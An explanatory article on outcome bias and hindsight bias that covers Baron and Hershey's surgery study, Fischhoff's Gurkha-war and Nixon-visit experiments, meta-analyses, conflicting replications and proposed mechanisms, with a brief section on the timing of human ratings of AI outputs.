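# Outcome bias and hindsight bias: how knowing the result changes our judgment of a decision

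## What is the difference between a bad decision and a bad outcome?

Outcome bias and hindsight bias are errors people make when they judge a decision after learning how it turned out. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the decision as better or worse because of its result. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable that result was. Psychologists have studied hindsight bias since the 1970s and outcome bias since the 1980s. Both matter when people have to answer for choices they made under uncertainty, as physicians and company managers regularly do.

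*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a case that separates a decision from its result. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition had chest pain that had forced him to give up work he enjoyed and interfered with his travel and recreation. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have this operation die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version of the story the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died. The versions were otherwise identical. Baron and Hershey asked participants to evaluate the physician's decision, and reminded them that this meant the quality of the thinking behind it. They had chosen the 8% figure after pilot work so that the decision would seem difficult.

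The quality of a decision is how good the choice was given the options, information and values at the time. Baron and Hershey take it to depend on how probable and how desirable each possible outcome was. In a later experiment, they asked participants to value ten more years with pain on a scale where a successful operation counts as 100 and death from surgery as 0. Expected-utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under risk, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. With an 8% risk of death, the operation scores 0.92 × 100 + 0.08 × 0 = 92. A patient who values ten years with pain at 80 does better to have the operation, and one who values them at 95 does better to decline. The calculation doesn't use the actual outcome, so it gives the same answer whether the patient lives or dies. If the risk of death had been 60%, the operation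 would have scored 40 and been a poor choice for the patient who values ten years with pain at 80, even if he survived.

An ex ante judgment takes the standpoint from before the outcome, and an ex post judgment takes the standpoint from afterwards. Decision quality should be judged ex ante, but people mostly judge decisions ex post, when they know the result. It may be right that the physician should have looked for another treatment or gathered more information about the risk, but Baron and Hershey point out that this criticism is equally true whether the patient lives or dies, and that a death only brings it to mind. The phrase "a bad decision" adds to the confusion because it can simply mean a decision that ended badly. Baron and Hershey quote the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, in which Antoine Arnauld already objected that people blame someone for bad effects that came about by chance.

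### Two definitions

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines hindsight bias as believing, once one knows of an event, that it was more predictable than it was beforehand. In its example, a voter gave Barack Obama about a 60% chance of becoming president in August 2008, when Obama accepted the Democratic nomination. After Obama won in November, the same voter concludes that the chance in August was at least 80%. The bias is the difference between the voter's two estimates of the August chance, here 20 percentage points or more. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), the reprint of a 1975 paper that helped to found the field, calls the tendency to see reported outcomes as having been more or less inevitable "creeping determinism".

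As Fischhoff points out, nobody can say what the true probability of a unique event was, so there is usually no correct figure to compare a single person's estimate with. Researchers instead look for a gap between two sets of estimates. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) describes this gap as hindsight judgments of an outcome's probability exceeding those made without knowing the outcome.

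People learn from events, so giving a higher estimate afterwards is not always an error. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four indistinguishable border wars, two of which the same side won. On hearing that this side has won a fifth, the judge may reasonably raise the estimate of its chances in such a war from 50% to something higher. But the judge would be wrong to think that the higher estimate could have been made before the result was known. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) says the bias arises when people do not realise how much an event has changed their picture of the world.

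Roese and Vohs describe a patient who sues her physician for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. Another physician, who has a more recent X-ray on which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have seen it. It is sensible to use the later image to treat the patient now, but expecting the first physician to have known what only that image could reveal is hindsight bias.

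Outcome bias means rating a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows about the decision. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) uses a shorter definition, in which people rate a decision more favourably when it succeeds than when the same decision fails. The shorter definition is adequate for experiments designed to rule out any legitimate use of the result. Outside the laboratory, the longer one is safer because a result can tell a judge something about the decision. Baron and Hershey's participants rated the physician's decision higher when the patient lived, though most of those asked said that the outcome should not count.

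### Two paths from the outcome to the verdict

Knowledge of an outcome can reach the verdict on a decision in two ways, which Baron and Hershey set out in a small diagram. Redrawn, it looks like this:

```
Outcome information -----------------------------> Evaluation of
       |                                           the decision
       |                                                ^
       +----> Judged probability of the outcome --------+
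```

On the lower path, knowing the result changes the reviewer's estimate of the probability. Suppose the heart patient values ten years with pain at 80. At a risk of 8%, the operation scores 92, so it is the better choice. A reviewer who reads the same file as the physician would also have put the risk at 8% before hearing the result. After she learns that the man died, it seems to her that anyone could have seen a risk of 25%. At that risk the operation scores only 75, and the decision looks like a mistake. She reasons correctly from the risk to the verdict, but hindsight bias has raised her estimate of the risk.

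On the upper path, the outcome affects the judgment of the decision directly, without changing the estimate of probability. Another reviewer accepts that the risk was 8%, agrees that this was all the physician had to go on, and still gives the decision a lower mark because the man died. Baron and Hershey set out to find this direct effect, and they isolated it by telling participants the probabilities, which leaves little room for hindsight bias. At the time, they thought hindsight bias probably distorts evaluations of decisions too, but noted that no one had shown it. They added that in real life the two biases could combine and distort a judgment more than either would alone.

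A reviewer who has inflated the risk might correct her verdict if she saw the figure the physician had, but a reviewer who accepted that figure from the start would learn nothing new from it.

Studies measure these effects on different scales, such as percentages or ratings from −30 to 30, so researchers often compare them using the effect size d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If d is 0.5, the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

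### Actor, judge and joint information

Whether it is a bias to let the outcome affect our judgment of a decision depends on what the decision maker and the evaluator each knew. Baron and Hershey divide information about the possible outcomes and their probabilities into three classes. Actor information is known only to the decision maker at the time of the decision, judge information is known only to the evaluator at the time of the evaluation, and joint information is known to both. The actor and the judge may be the same person at different times, as when someone looks back on their own choice.

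In the heart case, the 8% risk and the gain in life expectancy are joint information, and the patient's survival or death is judge information. A real case would normally contain actor information as well. For example, the physician might have noticed that the patient was unusually frail but not recorded it. A judge who hears that the patient died could then reasonably treat the death as weak evidence that the physician may have had grounds for expecting trouble.

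In a 1981 study discussed by Baron and Hershey, Mitchell and Kalb gave nurses descriptions of poor nursing, such as leaving a bed railing down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened. Knowing the outcome changed how probable the nurses thought it had been and how responsible they held the colleague. That may have been hindsight bias. But a fall might also be evidence about the patient, for instance that she was not alert or slept fitfully, and the nurse on duty could have known this when she left the railing down. The results don't show which explanation is right.

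To demonstrate outcome bias, a researcher has to give the judge everything relevant that the decision maker knew about the probabilities, along with the outcome. The outcome then reveals nothing more about the decision maker's knowledge, so if ratings still change with the outcome, the judge is giving it weight it does not deserve. Researchers need to take less care over the decision maker's values, since an outcome that happens to occur is not evidence of what the decision maker wanted. Outside such studies, a result can be reasonable evidence about a decision, especially when the judge has little other information.

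Even in a carefully designed experiment, participants may not believe what they read, and may suspect after a death that the physician knew more than the description states. Baron and Hershey concede that this could happen in their own experiments, but reply that the judgment would still be biased as long as the participant has no good reason for the disbelief. That seems right, although the outcome would then affect the judgment through a belief about what the physician knew, and its direct influence would explain less of the effect than it appears to.

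### Two neighbouring effects

*The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) used the phrase "curse of knowledge" for the inability of better-informed people to ignore their private information, even when ignoring it would be in their interest. That information need not be an outcome. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) describes an experiment in which children aged three to five judged whether a puppet knew what was inside a set of toys. Children who had seen the contents overestimated what the puppet knew. Children who had not seen them did not overestimate its ignorance, which suggests that the bias is more specific than a general habit of projecting one's own state of mind onto others.

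Usage varies. Ghrear and colleagues treat "curse of knowledge" and "hindsight bias" as two names for one difficulty, and Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, list the curse of knowledge and outcome bias among the "aliases" of hindsight bias. They reason that in every variant people find it hard to set aside privileged information when they reason from a less informed point of view. The grouping suits hindsight bias, which can count as the curse of knowledge applied to how things turned out, but it fits outcome bias less well. The reviewer who accepts the 8% and still marks the physician down may have described the physician's point of view correctly and erred only in grading the decision.

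Judging how much blame someone deserves is different from judging how well they decided. Walster reported in 1966 that people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was more severe. Baron and Hershey don't count this as outcome bias, because a question about responsibility can be a question about how much blame or punishment is due. One argument for punishing greater harm more heavily is that it is usually difficult to find out what a driver knew, and severe damage is some indication of negligence. Another is that such a rule might set a clearer precedent for other people, even when the facts of a case are known. Someone could accept both arguments and still hold that two drivers who took the same risk with the same information decided equally well. Baron and Hershey therefore asked about quality of thinking rather than responsibility.

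### Ratings and reviews of AI systems

The timing of a judgment also matters for AI systems, because developers train and test them partly on people's ratings of their outputs. Immediate feedback is a rating that a person gives before anyone knows the consequences of the output, as when a user reads a system's advice on which washing machine to buy and scores it right away. Consequence-based feedback is a rating that a person gives after learning the consequences, real or simulated, as when the user scores the same advice after a few months with the machine. A user who rates the advice right away can mistake plausible advice for good advice. Waiting gives the user more information, but they may then mark down sound advice because their particular machine happened to break. People investigating an incident cannot choose when to judge, because an investigation begins after something has gone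 wrong. They already know about the damage when they start judging how the system behaved and how its developers and operators acted.

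## How was hindsight bias shown, and does the finding replicate?

Baruch Fischhoff ran the first direct tests of hindsight bias for his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and published them in 1975. He gave students short passages about events they were unlikely to know. One described the war that British forces in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 to stop them raiding the northern frontier of Bengal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave fighters on ground that suited raiding. The older British commanders were used to fighting on plains, the troops suffered from extremes of heat and cold, and the officers learned caution only after "sharp reverses". The passage broke off before the end of the war.

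The students divided 100% among four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement, and a stalemate with one. Fischhoff assigned them at random to five groups of about 20. One group read only the passage. The other four read it with an added sentence that presented one of the endings, a different one for each group, as what had really happened. The British won the war, so three of these groups read a false report. The false reports helped the experiment because students who knew the history would have favoured a British victory whichever ending they were given, and so could not have produced a shift towards the other endings.

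All the students estimated how probable each ending had been in the light of the passage. These are the average answers, in per cent, of English-speaking students at the Hebrew University:

| Ending reported to the group | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no settlement | Stalemate with settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | 57.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
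| Gurkha victory | 30.3 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 25.7 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 9.9 |
| Stalemate with settlement | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 27.0 |

Students who read only the passage gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who also read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Most of the increase came from a lower estimate for a stalemate without a settlement, which fell from 32.3% to 15.3%. False reports also raised estimates for the outcomes they described. A report of a Gurkha victory raised the estimated chance of that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%, and reports of the two kinds of stalemate raised their estimates by about 15 percentage points each.

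Fischhoff used three more passages, one about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two about patients in psychotherapy. He gave two of the four passages to a second class, which made six runs with 547 students and 24 reported endings. In all 24 cases, students who had read that an ending occurred thought it more probable than students who had read only the passage. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Because the probabilities of a passage's four endings add up to 100%, they average 25%, so the typical rise was from about that level to about 36%.

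The Gurkha figures above are among the stronger results. To save space, Fischhoff printed the estimates from only four of the six runs. The 16 differences in those four runs average 13.5 points, so the eight differences in the other two must have averaged only about 5.4.

Fischhoff also expressed the effect in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. On average, telling people an ending roughly doubled the odds they gave it. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), in a chapter first published in 1978 as *Cognitive Biases*, overstates this as a doubling of the perceived probability. In the Gurkha example, the perceived odds of a British victory rose by a factor of 2.6, but the perceived probability rose by a factor of only 1.7.

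Slightly over 70% of students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than the average student who had not read one did. Only 2.1% thought the reported ending had been certain. When Fischhoff reported an ending, the odds students gave it changed more if it was less expected.

The reports also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated every statement in the passage from 1 to 7 for its relevance to how the war ended. Among Hebrew-speaking students, the statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 4.28 when the passage had no ending, 5.78 when it said the British won, and 4.11 when it said the Gurkhas won. If the British won, the reverses seem to have taught them how to win. Students rated other facts as relevant whichever outcome they read, such as the governor-general's decision to deal with the Gurkhas once and for all.

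### Answering as if one did not know

A higher estimate after the result is not in itself an error, as Fischhoff's example of the border wars showed, so in Experiment 2 he tested whether students could set the reported ending aside. He gave 80 other students the four passages, each with a reported ending, and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They mostly failed. On average, they gave the reported ending 9.2 points more than uninformed students had, which was not significantly smaller than the 10.8-point difference in Experiment 1. Their estimate for the reported ending was higher in 13 of 16 comparisons. Across all four endings, the answers in 14 of the 16 groups were closer to those of people who had used the outcome than to those of people who had never heard it.

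Experiment 2 had no uninformed group of its own, so Fischhoff compared its students with the uninformed groups from Experiment 1. Part of any difference could have come from differences between the classes. His Experiment 3 avoided this problem. He asked 94 students to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Some of the 94 had been told an ending and some had not. Those who had been told an ending gave guesses for it that were 8.7 points higher on average, and were higher in 14 of 16 comparisons. A reviewer asked what a decision maker could have foreseen has a similar task, because she also has to work out how things looked to someone who did not know the result.

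### Remembering a real prediction

Asking people what they would have predicted is called the hypothetical design. In the memory design, people make a prediction before the event and try to recall it afterwards. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, used the memory design to study predictions about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Israeli students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, Fischhoff and Beyth unexpectedly asked them to recall their original probabilities and fill in the questionnaire again with the same answers. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

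For each student, Fischhoff and Beyth counted how many remembered probabilities had moved towards what the student believed had happened and how many had moved away. If memory errors were random, about half the students should have had more probabilities move towards the outcome than away from it. For events that students believed had occurred, about three-quarters did. The share was 67% when students recalled their predictions after two weeks and 84% when they did so after three to six months, though the difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

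These percentages count people, so they don't measure how far anyone's memory shifted. A line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers gives an estimate of the shift. On that line, students who had originally given an event a 50% chance remembered giving it about 73% if they believed it had happened, and about 39% if they believed it had not. Some of the medians are based on five or fewer answers, so these figures are rough.

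The bias was weaker for events that students thought had not happened. Only 57% of students tended to remember giving these events lower probabilities than they actually had, which is not clearly different from chance. The share was 64% after two weeks and 51% after several months, so a longer delay did not strengthen the bias for these events. The CIA chapter reports that the bias grew with time for both kinds of event, but Fischhoff and Beyth found this only for events that students thought had occurred. They suggest that people may pay less attention to reports of things that failed to happen.

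Many students also dropped out of the study. Only 53% of those who had made predictions were in class for the second questionnaire. Fischhoff and Beyth posted it to the absentees who had left an address, and 119 people took part in both stages.

Because students misremembered their predictions, they overlooked outcomes that should have surprised them. Of the events they had originally given no chance, they later believed that 10% had happened, and of those they had given a 5% chance, they believed that 16% had happened. But when Fischhoff and Beyth used the remembered probabilities instead, very few events below 30% had come true. A student looking back would have concluded that the visits had gone much as expected and seen little reason to predict differently next time.

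### What the two designs measure

An advantage of the memory design is that researchers know what each person predicted, so a wrong recollection is an error whatever the true probability of the event was. However, people who remember their answers exactly cannot show the bias, and those who have forgotten must reconstruct them. Fischhoff and Beyth told students who could not remember a probability to give the one they would have given on the eve of the visit. Their study therefore mixed recall with reconstruction, probably with more reconstruction after longer delays.

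In the hypothetical design, participants have no earlier answer to remember, so they all have to reconstruct what they would have predicted. Researchers can run the study in one sitting and randomly assign people to learn the outcome or not. However, because they can only compare groups, they can show that informed people on average overstate what they would have predicted, but can't measure how much a particular person does.

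Fischhoff and Beyth also tried something close to the hypothetical design, asking 64 students who had made no predictions what probabilities they would have given before a visit. They compared these answers with the median predictions of students who had made predictions beforehand. About two-thirds showed the bias for events they believed had happened. Making a prediction beforehand therefore seems to offer little protection against the bias, although comparing people's answers with other people's medians is less exact than comparing them with their own earlier predictions.

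A later experiment by Fischhoff, which the CIA chapter describes, compared the designs. People answered factual questions from almanacs and encyclopedias and rated their confidence. Some later saw questions they had already answered, now with the correct answers marked, and had to reproduce their original responses. Others saw new questions of similar difficulty, also with the answers marked, and had to respond as if they had not seen the answers. Both groups overstated what they had known or would have known, and the overstatement was larger for the new questions. In two runs, people who saw new questions gave the correct answer a higher probability than would be expected if it had not been marked, on 19 and 20 of the 25 items respectively.

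Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event*, distinguish two main forms of hindsight bias: distorted estimates of an event's probability and distorted memories of one's own judgments. The memory distortion also affects numerical estimates. In one experiment they describe, people who learned that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high remembered their original guesses as closer to 300 than they had been.

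### How large is the effect?

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found similar average effects. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of r = 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more probable. If the groups compared are equal in size, this equals a d of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) used 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42).

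If both sets of estimates follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who does not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. In Fischhoff's first experiment, 70% of informed students gave estimates above the uninformed average. On the same assumption, that corresponds to a d of about 0.5, which is somewhat larger than the typical effect.

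Christensen-Szalanski and Willham call the overall effect of hindsight bias small and argue that it may be less worrying than researchers commonly assumed. They estimate that it would lead between 0% and 27% of people to decide differently, depending on how familiar the task is and what kind of outcome information they get.

The average also covers very different tasks. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events and case histories. The effect is therefore probably below the overall average when people review real decisions. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones.

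Guilbault and colleagues included 83 published studies and 12 unpublished ones. Journals tend to prefer clear results, so an average based mainly on published work may be too high. The narrow confidence interval does not rule this out, since it reflects only the spread of the results the researchers found. A better check is to repeat an original experiment with more people.

### Two replications with different results

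Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely replicated Fischhoff's Experiment 2 with 890 participants and found clear hindsight bias, with an average d of 0.60. In a second study, with 608 participants, they replicated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) on hindsight bias in judgments about the future and found an average d of 0.40. Both effects are at least as large as the average in the meta-analyses.

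Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same Experiment 2 with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between informed and uninformed judgments. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the data. When they pooled all the comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was d = 0.12. They conclude that the original experiment replicates poorly. They also tested whether people with more depressive symptoms show more hindsight bias, as some memory studies had suggested, and found no association.

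The abstract of the preprint by Seda and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37 for the pooled effect. A confidence interval for d is normally roughly symmetric around the estimate, but the midpoint of this one is 0.22, which doesn't match the reported estimate. One of the three numbers is therefore probably a misprint. If the estimate should be 0.22, or the upper limit should be 0.17, the figures fit together exactly and the Brazilian data show a small hindsight bias. If the lower limit is missing a minus sign, the interval includes zero and the data are compatible with no bias. In each of these cases the upper limit is at most 0.37, which is below the average of 0.39 in the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues and far below the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found. The two replications therefore disagree whichever number is wrong.

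The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online register of replication attempts, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's paper and two failed ones. The second failure is a 2024 study by Pinto, which also looked at depressive symptoms. Its result, as the register quotes it, matches the abstract by Seda and colleagues almost word for word. The register's entry for *Inaction Inertia Effect* (Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), a replication of an unrelated finding, includes Leonardo Restani Seda Pinto as an author, while the journal's page for that article lists him as Leonardo Seda. Pinto and Seda are therefore very probably the same person, and the two entries probably describe the same participants. Although this isn't confirmed, it would be unwise to count them as independent failures, so the more cautious count is one success and one failure.

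Both replications used the hypothetical design, so the difference between that design and the memory design cannot explain why their results conflict. Sample size explains part of the conflict. If Seda and colleagues divided their 431 participants evenly among five groups, as Fischhoff did in Experiment 1, each group had about 86 people. With a true effect of 0.39, a comparison between two groups of that size would reach statistical significance a little over 70% of the time, so some non-significant results would be normal. With 890 participants divided the same way, it would reach significance about 95% of the time. But a small sample makes an estimate less precise without pushing it towards zero, and the pooled estimate from Brazil is so low that chance seems an unlikely explanation.

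The passages might matter more. In Fischhoff's own Experiment 2, the reported ending of the Gurkha war gained only about 1 point on average, compared with about 8 points for the Atlanta passage and 13 to 14 for the therapy cases. He could explain this only as sampling error, and his Experiment 3 fits that explanation. There, the Gurkha passage produced a gain of almost 9 points, while the gain for one of the therapy cases dropped from 13 points to under 4. Such swings are not surprising with about 20 students in each group. They also make the original experiment a poor guide to how large an effect any one passage should produce, so a sound replication could get a weak result from the same materials.

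The materials used case histories, which tend to produce smaller effects than almanac questions and could help to explain a low figure, but the outcomes were neutral, which tends to produce larger effects. The Brazilian participants' distance from a colonial war in Nepal is not a convincing explanation either, because Fischhoff's Israeli students were just as far removed from it. Inattention may be a better explanation. The experiment depends on a single added sentence, and anyone who skims past it or does not believe it has no knowledge of the outcome to bias their judgment. If more of the Brazilian participants did so, their average effect would be smaller.

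Chen and colleagues provide the stronger evidence that Experiment 2 replicates, because they had about twice as many participants and their result was closer to earlier research. The average of the two results, weighted by sample size, is a d of about 0.44, but they differ too much to establish the size of the effect. The evidence for hindsight bias in general is stronger because it also includes studies that used other materials and findings that people misremember predictions they had actually made.

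## Why does the past look more predictable once we know the result?

Researchers have traced hindsight bias to how people absorb new information, rebuild forgotten estimates, look for causes and protect their self-image. Blank, Musch and Pohl conclude that no single theory accounts for every form of the bias, probably because several processes produce it. Still, the explanations make different predictions, and some experiments have tested them against each other. The explanations also differ on whether someone who knows an outcome can recover the view they would have had without it.

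### Three judgments under one name

Roese and Vohs distinguish three levels of hindsight bias. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier estimate. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, and foreseeability is the belief that one knew it would. After Obama won in 2008, a voter might wrongly remember having given him an 80% chance. She might also think that the economy had made his victory certain, or feel that she had known he would win.

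These judgments do not always change together. An engineer who finds a hidden crack in a broken part may conclude that the part was bound to fail but that nobody could have known. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated how foreseeable and how inevitable an outcome was, before and after learning what happened. Their foreseeability ratings fell by 12.6 points on average and their inevitability ratings by 8.5, which is the reverse of hindsight bias. Yet their memories of what they had expected shifted 7.2 points towards the outcome.

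Roese and Vohs suggest that the levels of hindsight bias build on one another, so believing that one foresaw an event can strengthen the belief that it was inevitable. In this study, both beliefs weakened, but memory distortion increased. Roese and Vohs called the evidence for their scheme sparse.

Many experiments on the causes of hindsight bias measure how people misremember their own predictions. Such errors matter less to someone reviewing another person's decision, who mostly needs to know what that person could have foreseen.

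### Absorbing the outcome

Fischhoff proposed that as soon as people hear an outcome, they combine it with everything else they know about the event, which makes it harder to recall how things looked before. If he is right, an outcome should change which facts come to mind as well as the probability people give. Students in his experiment who had read that the British won did rate the British officers' setbacks as more relevant than other students did.

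Roese and Vohs describe two later experiments that support this account. Louie recorded people's spontaneous thoughts about a company's shares and found that most fitted the direction in which the price had moved. Carli had people read about a romantic encounter, which in one version ended in rape. A week later, those who had read that version misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending. Roese and Vohs explain such results by selective activation, in which new information strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the others inactive. Those other memories may therefore still exist, even if they no longer come to mind.

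### Failed recall and biased reconstruction

Knowing the answer to a question could make it harder for people to remember their original estimate, or it could distort the guess they make when they can't remember it. *Decomposing the hindsight bias* (Erdfelder and Buchner, 1998) developed a statistical model to measure the two effects separately. *Explaining individual differences in cognitive processes underlying hindsight bias* (Coolin, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. People answer questions such as "How long is the Nile?", later see the correct answers to half of them, and then try to recall all their original answers. Their recall on the other half shows how well they remember when they haven't seen the correct answer.

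```
Try to recall the original estimate
   |
   +-- success (probability rC if no answer was shown,
   |            rE if the answer was shown)
   |        --> original estimate, no bias
   |
   +-- failure --> reconstruct the estimate
            |
            +-- without bias
            +-- with a shift towards the answer (b),
                or by giving the answer itself (c)
```

Four of the model's 13 parameters are core. The difference rC − rE is the recollection bias, the share of estimates that people fail to retrieve because they saw the answer. The parameter b is the probability that, once retrieval has failed, people reconstruct their estimate with a bias. Researchers estimate b from the order of the original estimate, the recalled estimate and the correct answer, for instance whether the recalled estimate lies between the other two.

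Suppose people recall 40% of their estimates when they have not seen the answers and 37% when they have. For every 100 questions whose answers they have seen, they recall three fewer estimates and have to reconstruct 63. If b is 0.3, about 19 of those 63 shift towards the answer. The 40% and the value of b are invented, but the three-point gap is realistic. Coolin and colleagues report that the gap averaged three points in a 2007 review of 11 studies, ranging from −5 to 22 points across 34 conditions. Most of the bias in memory experiments therefore seems to arise during reconstruction.

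The two effects also change differently with age. *Age differences in hindsight bias* (2019) combined nine studies with 366 young and 368 older adults. Seeing the answer impaired recall about equally in both groups, but it was more likely to distort the older adults' reconstructions. Coolin and colleagues found that older adults who were better at suppressing irrelevant information had less reconstruction bias, but this relationship was not significant among younger adults.

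Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias also appears in the hypothetical design.

### Anchoring or learning?

Erdfelder and Buchner's model identifies where the bias arises, but doesn't explain why reconstructed guesses shift towards the answer. Suppose someone guesses that a jam doughnut contains 15 grams of sugar, learns that it contains 29, and later remembers guessing 25. She may have started from 29, known that her guess was lower, and adjusted too little, which psychologists call anchoring. On the knowledge-updating account, she instead learned from the answer that sweet foods contain more sugar than she had thought, estimated the doughnut's sugar again, and mistook the new estimate of 25 for a memory of her original guess.

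Kreis (2025), in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*, describes an early test by Nestler and colleagues. Participants judged strangers' personalities from photographs and then saw how the strangers had rated themselves. The judgments they recalled were closer to those ratings and also relied more on informative cues, such as neatness as a sign of conscientiousness. This suggests learning but does not rule out anchoring, because moving every judgment part of the way towards the strangers' ratings would also make them agree better with any cue that predicts those ratings.

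Gross, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, found a way to separate the two. They drew on earlier research showing that people who learn the populations of a few countries make better estimates for other countries, because they gain a better sense of the usual range. In their first experiment, participants estimated populations, saw the true values, tried to recall their original estimates and then made new ones. Their recollections shifted towards the true values, and their estimates for new countries improved. But seeing the true values might have caused these changes independently.

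In the second experiment, Gross and colleagues therefore showed one group the populations of other countries. If people update their knowledge, seeing these figures should distort their memories even though they never learn the correct answers to the original questions. Another group saw the correct answers labelled as something unrelated, such as film budgets. Participants could anchor on these numbers but could not learn anything about populations from them. The group that saw other countries' populations showed hindsight bias, and the group that saw the false labels did not.

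*Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment with the sugar content of foods, which is more familiar to most people than populations. The analysis included 300 participants, who each estimated the sugar in 32 foods. The table gives the estimated change in average error, in grams, from the original estimates. A negative number means the answers became more accurate.

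| What the group saw | Recalled estimates | Estimates for new foods |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar content of the same foods | −2.88 | −6.59 |
| Sugar content of other foods | −2.25 | −3.71 |
| The same numbers, labelled as longitudes of cities | +0.87 | +0.52 |
| An unrelated text | +1.10 | −0.92 |

Only the groups that learned about sugar showed clear hindsight bias, remembering their estimates as more accurate than they had been. The data were 268 times more likely with this bias than without it in the group that saw the same foods, and 80 times more likely in the group that saw other foods. Kreis and colleagues also tested whether the average of the false longitudes, or the last few shown, had influenced memory, and found no sign that either had.

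The result for other foods fits the usual definition of hindsight bias only loosely, because these participants never learned the outcome that was supposed to bias them. Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021) had acknowledged this in the title of a poster on country populations, *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*. The food result is still good evidence about the mechanism. A person's memory can shift towards a number she has not seen if she has learned enough to estimate that number better.

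Learning does not explain all the results in the table. People's recalled estimates improved less than their estimates for new foods, but the two should have improved equally if people were simply estimating again. Kreis and colleagues suggest that people also used traces of their original answers. Participants who saw the same foods also learned more about new foods than those who saw other foods did, yet their hindsight bias was not clearly larger. If the same updated knowledge causes both the learning and the bias, more learning should bring more bias. Gross and colleagues found no such difference in learning when people estimated populations, so the difference may not be stable.

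Kreis and colleagues also found that both effects were larger for kinds of food that people had judged badly at first. In the group that saw the same foods, the average error for drinks started at about 20 grams and fell by 9.5 grams for new items and 5.1 grams for recalled ones. For oils and fats, it started at about 7 grams and fell by 4.2 grams for new items and 1.9 grams for recalled ones. This pattern is consistent with the two effects having a common source, but larger errors also leave more room for any kind of improvement.

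Anchoring may play a larger part in other settings. Participants saw all the values before they recalled any estimates, and Kreis and colleagues accept that a number might act as an anchor if people saw it immediately before recalling an estimate. They propose a test with longer delays, because what people learn about the range of a domain can last for up to four months. A bias that comes from learning should therefore last too, whereas anchoring should fade as people forget the particular values. So far, the evidence that learning causes part of the bias comes from overlapping research teams and from numerical estimates, a different task from judging how likely a war or an operation was to end badly.

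### Finding a cause

When people learn how an event such as a war or an accident ended, they look for causes, and the ending seems more inevitable once the causes form a coherent story. Roese and Vohs call this sense-making. People don't look for causes in the same way when they learn a fact such as the sugar content of a doughnut. Sense-making predicts more hindsight bias for outcomes that are easy to explain, but anchoring does not.

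Several studies they review found this pattern. Surprising outcomes also fit it, because they can increase hindsight bias only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Thinking about what might have been can either weaken or strengthen the bias. A tennis player who has lost may see the defeat as less inevitable if she simply imagines winning. But if she thinks she would have won had she trained harder, she has found a cause for the defeat, and it may seem more predictable.

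Roese and Vohs summarise Dawes's argument that people simplify causes when they look back. People accept that a future event could have many causes and that each cause could have many effects. Once they know the outcome, they trace it back to a few causes, neglect chance and forget that the same causes could have led to something else.

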